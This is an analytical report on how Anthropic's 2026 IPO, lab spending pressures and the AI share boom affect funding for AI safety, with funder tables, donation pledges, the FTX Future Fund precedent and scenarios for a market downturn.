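Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). At the $83 share price that Anthropic (2026) announced, about $79.4 billion went to the company before fees and the rest went to existing shareholders.

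Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October and, after its listing, has around $210 billion. That would cover about two years of computing bills, at their average annual level through 2030, even if it had no revenue. The listing has therefore made it less likely that Anthropic will have to cut safety work to stay solvent.

It has also given Anthropic a new reason to avoid disappointing investors. The company's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz describes as not good by its standards. Its adjusted operating margin was 11%, or about $1.8 billion of profit on $16.8 billion of revenue. Cutting $200 million from safety salaries and outside testing would have raised that profit by about 11%. Caskey and Ozel's results suggest that a manager slightly short of a forecast could find such a cut tempting.

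A short pause in training would barely affect the same quarter's profit, because the lab would owe the same amount for computing and customers would keep paying for its existing models. It would reduce profit later, when the next model arrived late. Quarterly targets are therefore probably a greater threat to routine safety spending than to the occasional pause.

Anthropic's founders have some protection from this pressure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the main arrangements:

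- As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its mission of developing AI responsibly.
- A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally chooses a majority of the directors.
- The founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters that shareholders decide, though not on the directors that the trust chooses.
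- The company's "strategic business partners" mostly hold shares without votes.

The last arrangement matters for circular financing because these partners presumably include Anthropic's main suppliers. A cloud company with non-voting shares can't vote out directors who support a pause, but it could still pressure Anthropic through the price or supply of the computing power Anthropic needs from it.

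The founders probably have the final say. Mowshowitz concludes that they and the employees can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks competent at governance but not focused on AI safety. Most people who could stop a risky project would also lose a lot of money if the share price fell. The founders are free, but not obliged, to ignore impatient shareholders.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for shares in a company with a duty to anyone besides its shareholders. The record sale makes a large discount look unlikely. Investors may have trusted Anthropic to handle safety well, or expected the duty to cost them very little. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. If he is right, a future pause could surprise investors and be harder to defend.

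On November 18, the day Anthropic set its share price, the Center for AI Safety and a coalition of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accuse the company of racing to build AI that improves itself even though it warns that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors. Signatories include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, as well as people who want AI to develop as fast as possible.

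In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety linked its criticism directly to the coming share sale. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the organization also accuses Anthropic of weakening its pause commitment and lobbying to weaken safety bills.

The filing offers support for the charge about self-improving AI. According to Mowshowitz, the core of Anthropic's business plan is using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. But Anthropic could have been telling investors about a plan it would have followed anyway, so the statement isn't evidence that investors or suppliers caused it to change its safety policy. Nor is it evidence that Anthropic's rivals are safer, since it describes them as being in the same race.

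Anthropic's shares rose on their first day of trading, the day after the critics published their statement. This is weak evidence that the statement didn't worry investors, because the price could have risen further without it. But it does suggest that a damaged reputation for safety doesn't yet cost a company much money.

### How much do labs spend on safety?

No lab publishes enough to show whether its safety budget is growing faster or more slowly than the rest of its spending. US accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development costs, but not the share spent on safety. A lab that goes public therefore discloses much more about its computing bills than about its safety spending.

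OpenAI made the clearest public promise. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to that problem over the next four years. People familiar with the team's work told Fortune in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote when he resigned that it had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

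This episode is good evidence that safety researchers can lose a competition for chips. It is weaker evidence that financial commitments squeeze safety work, because chips were scarce in 2023 and 2024 and OpenAI might have favored its products even if it had owned all its chips outright. The episode also came well before the largest circular deals.

The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. By OpenAI's figures, its computing capacity, measured in electrical power, roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity would have been about 2% of what the company had in 2025.

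The 20% cost of OpenAI's new monitoring is a different measure, so it doesn't show that the company has now kept its promise to the superalignment team. Monitoring protects the company from its current models, whereas the team was meant to solve problems with much more capable ones. A lab could spend heavily on monitoring and still neglect that research.

Any published total for safety spending would depend on what the lab counted. Suppose a lab spends $40 billion a year, including $0.5 billion on long-term safety research, $1.5 billion on monitoring and $3 billion on computer security. It could truthfully report that it spends 1.25% of its budget on safety if it counts only the research, 5% if it adds monitoring, or 12.5% if it also adds computer security. Even training that makes a model follow instructions better could count as safety work, although the lab would pay for it anyway to please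 customers.

Staff numbers have similar problems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people working there on the long-term risks of AI had left. They left for various reasons, including a loss of trust in the company, so the fall wasn't simply a budget cut. AI systems also now do some of the research, which makes the size of a safety team a weaker measure of how much work it can do. A lab that wanted to show its bills weren't crowding out safety could publish the share of its research computing that goes to safety each quarter, using the same definition every time.

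## How much does outside funding for AI safety depend on the AI boom?

Outside funding for AI safety depends heavily on the boom. Roughly 60% to 75% of what the main outside funders expect to give in 2026 will come from early investors in Anthropic or from a foundation that owns part of OpenAI. A crash in AI shares would reduce this funding, but probably over several years and by a smaller percentage than the shares fell, because the largest donors have signed multi-year grants or give away only a small part of their wealth each year.

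### Who pays

The best public list is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by a website where donors fund projects directly. Its figures, in millions of dollars, are:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, and his wife, Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Shares in OpenAI |
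| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Wealthy donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Unclear |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | More than a dozen donors, none from major AI companies |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder, and Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and smaller donors |
| Six smaller funders | 32 | 93 | Mixed |
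| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

These totals are rough. Manifund describes many of its figures as best guesses and counts some money twice when one funder gives to another. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is probably the least reliable entry. By November the foundation hadn't published a list of its grants for "AI resilience", a category that also includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people.

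Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion this year, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its 2025 figure is lower than Manifund's because it covers fewer kinds of grant.

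Some of the funders on this list draw on the same fortunes. Moskovitz pays for most of Coefficient's work, nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and part of Lightcone Commons. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested in it. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences among the principal supporters who committed that money to the research group. Schmidt Sciences' money comes from a former chief executive of Google, and a fall in technology shares would hurt all three funders.

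Government funding depends less on the AI boom because governments rely on taxes. Britain gave the forerunner of its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023. In the United States, a program run by two federal research agencies is offering university teams about $1.5 million each to work on controlling and understanding AI. Tax revenue also falls in a recession, but a government can borrow to keep a small institute open.

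Some public programs also use the industry's money. Backers of the British institute's Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. In October Nvidia promised British researchers computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, which would put Nvidia among the ten largest funders in the table, although it is contributing its own product rather than cash.

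### How closely the largest donors' money follows AI shares

Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, so he could fund safety research even if every AI lab failed. But he also has a stake in Anthropic worth billions, according to a New York Times report quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). He and his wife moved the stake into a nonprofit last year so that they wouldn't profit personally (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The transfer removes a conflict of interest, but the amount available for charity still depends on Anthropic's share price.

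Coefficient's recent spending also looks hard to sustain without new money. This year it has promised $1 billion to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, on top of the $1 billion for AI safety. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* implied that Moskovitz was worth about $10 billion. The two promises equal a fifth of that, although Coefficient will pay some of the money over several years and other donors will provide part of it. Those donors gave more than $200 million through Coefficient in 2025, across all causes (Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*). According to Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, Tuna has said that she and Moskovitz are approaching a rate of giving that would use up their fortune.

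Expectations of AI wealth are already affecting grants. Coefficient says it is expanding partly because AI is advancing quickly and partly to prepare charities for a possible influx of new donors. If those donors don't appear, some groups will have hired staff whom no other funder can afford to support.

The OpenAI Foundation is in almost the opposite position. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, according to the tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that it has since approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million. The $1 billion is only 0.6% of its assets.

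If OpenAI's value halved, the foundation could still give $1 billion a year by spending 1.2% of its assets. The difficulty would be selling its shares, because OpenAI isn't publicly traded and buyers might be scarce in a slump. How much the foundation gives to AI safety seems to depend much more on its staff and priorities than on OpenAI's exact valuation.

### Anthropic's promised donations

Donations linked to Anthropic could eventually be much larger than everything in the table. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources:

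- Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23, into a Public Benefit Fund.
- Employees have pledged about $23 billion of shares, and the company would add roughly $53 billion to match them. Both figures assume a price of $95 a share.
- The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the $83 offering price. The filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

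Together, the first two sources were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share and $144 billion at $87.64, the closing price two trading days after the shares' debut. Each $1 change in the share price changes their value by about $1.6 billion, nearly as much as all the funders in the table expect to give to AI safety this year.

The Public Benefit Fund would also grow faster than the company. Its board can add another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. After the first addition, the fund's stake would have risen from 5% to 7% of a company worth 1.5 times as much, so its assets would be 2.1 times as large.

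Very little of this money is likely to reach safety researchers soon. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, and the founders may have to wait until November. Employees can put shares in donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing the money to a working charity. The cash from Anthropic's share sale protects the company's own safety budget, but a crash in the next few months could shrink the donations before the restrictions on selling shares end.

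Much of the money will also go to things other than outside safety work. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company will keep safety research in-house, and suggests the fund might support traditional charities or people who lose income to AI. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public (Stan, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026). About 5% of that would double this year's outside safety funding.

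Some of the groups best placed to check AI labs can't accept donations from the labs' employees. The evaluator METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives and has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Such groups will still need donors without close ties to a lab, however rich the labs' employees become.

### What a fall in AI shares would do to grants

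Suppose a donor has $10 billion, with 70% of it in AI shares. The AI shares then fall by half and don't recover, while the donor's other investments keep their value, so the donor loses $3.5 billion, or 35% of the total. The table compares giving 5% of current wealth each year with giving 5% of average wealth over the latest three years. For simplicity, investment income replaces whatever the donor gives away.

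| | Wealth | Grants: 5% of current wealth | Grants: 5% of three-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $10 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| First year after | $6.5 billion | $325 million | $442 million |
| Second year after | $6.5 billion | $325 million | $383 million |
| Third year after | $6.5 billion | $325 million | $325 million |

Averaging provides an extra $175 million over the three years and gives charities time to find other donors. But it doesn't prevent the cut, and the donor has to sell more shares while prices are low.

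Multi-year grants protect the groups that already have them at the expense of new applicants. If half of the donor's original $500 million pays for grants signed in earlier years, the donor still owes that $250 million after the fall. The first rule then leaves $75 million for new grants, 70% less than before, and the second leaves $192 million, 23% less. Coefficient has recently approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Both groups could probably get through a short slump, but a researcher hoping to start a new group in 2028 has no existing grant to rely on.

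Diversification helps more, but only if the new investments don't fall too. With 20% of the fortune in AI shares instead of 70%, the same crash would cost the donor 10% of the fortune. A donor who sold Anthropic shares to buy a technology index fund would be only partly diversified. However, a donor who diversified early by selling Anthropic shares in February missed a roughly fourfold rise by the time the company listed, and so has less to give away now.

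### What happened when FTX collapsed

The closest precedent is the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX. Its charitable arm launched the Future Fund in February 2022, and by the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. By September the total was around $160 million. The fund also supported other causes, such as preventing pandemics, so AI safety lost less than these totals suggest.

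The fund's staff resigned on November 10, 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Groups that had hired people or signed leases relying on those promises suffered most.

Groups could also lose money they had already received, because FTX's administrators could try to recover payments made before the bankruptcy. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several groups training people for AI safety work, agreed to return $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The administrators investigated $6.5 million of payments to the Center for AI Safety and sued Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, for nearly $5 million. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, chose to give up a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money belonged to FTX's customers.

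Other donors stepped in but couldn't replace all the lost money. Within weeks, Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost Future Fund money, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered faster grants. But Open Philanthropy had paused most new commitments in AI safety and related fields. It ended the pause in January 2023 and set a higher standard for grants. Its resources had shrunk because Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost almost two thirds of its market value in 2022. That summer, before FTX failed, it had cut its planned giving to GiveWell's charities from $500 million to $350 million after the stock market fell.

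An AI crash would differ from FTX's collapse because nobody would claw back donations of shares that employees had earned legitimately, as Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pandemics, told Transformer. Charities that had already sold their shares could keep the money.

The field's dependence on one funder is more worrying now than it was in 2022. If a crash led Coefficient to cut its $1 billion in funding by 35%, the other funders in the table, excluding the OpenAI Foundation, would have to give 58% more than they plan to this year to fill the gap. Many of them would be losing money in the same crash. On paper, the OpenAI Foundation could easily fill the gap, but independent researchers might not want to rely on a foundation whose wealth is in OpenAI shares.

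### Would a bust be good or bad for safety?

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". That overstates how much of today's money comes from the labs, but describes the direction of change fairly well. The boom has helped increase Coefficient's safety commitments about sixfold in two years, but it has increased the labs' spending even faster. At their recent growth rates, OpenAI's spending on computing would rise ninefold in two years and Anthropic's 16-fold. All the outside funders together expect to give about 5% of Anthropic's current annualized spending on computing.

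A bust would reverse both trends. Suppose that highly dangerous AI is three years away and outside funders give $100 a year, or $300 in total. A bust cuts their giving to $65 a year but delays the danger by a year, so they give $260 over four years. Annual funding falls by 35%, but the total falls by only 13%. If salaries and computing also became 15% cheaper, the $260 would buy slightly more than $300 would have bought without the bust.

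Cheaper hiring could matter more than this suggests. Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and it is encouraging grantees to raise salaries and buy more computing power. Researchers at the labs would be easier to recruit if their shares had lost most of their value and their employers were cutting jobs. They would also need salaries, whereas some researchers who leave during a boom can afford to work unpaid.

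The argument depends mostly on how long a bust would delay dangerous AI. If progress in algorithms continued and the delay were only three months, outside funders would give $211 instead of $300, and a 15% fall in costs wouldn't make up for it. Safety groups could also lose experienced teams that take years to rebuild, and a government facing a recession might put AI regulation aside. But extra time would help in ways that grants can't, because some experiments and laws take years regardless of spending. A severe bust that slowed the labs by a year would probably help safety on balance, while a fall in share prices that left the labs' spending intact would mostly reduce funding for the people who check the labs' work.
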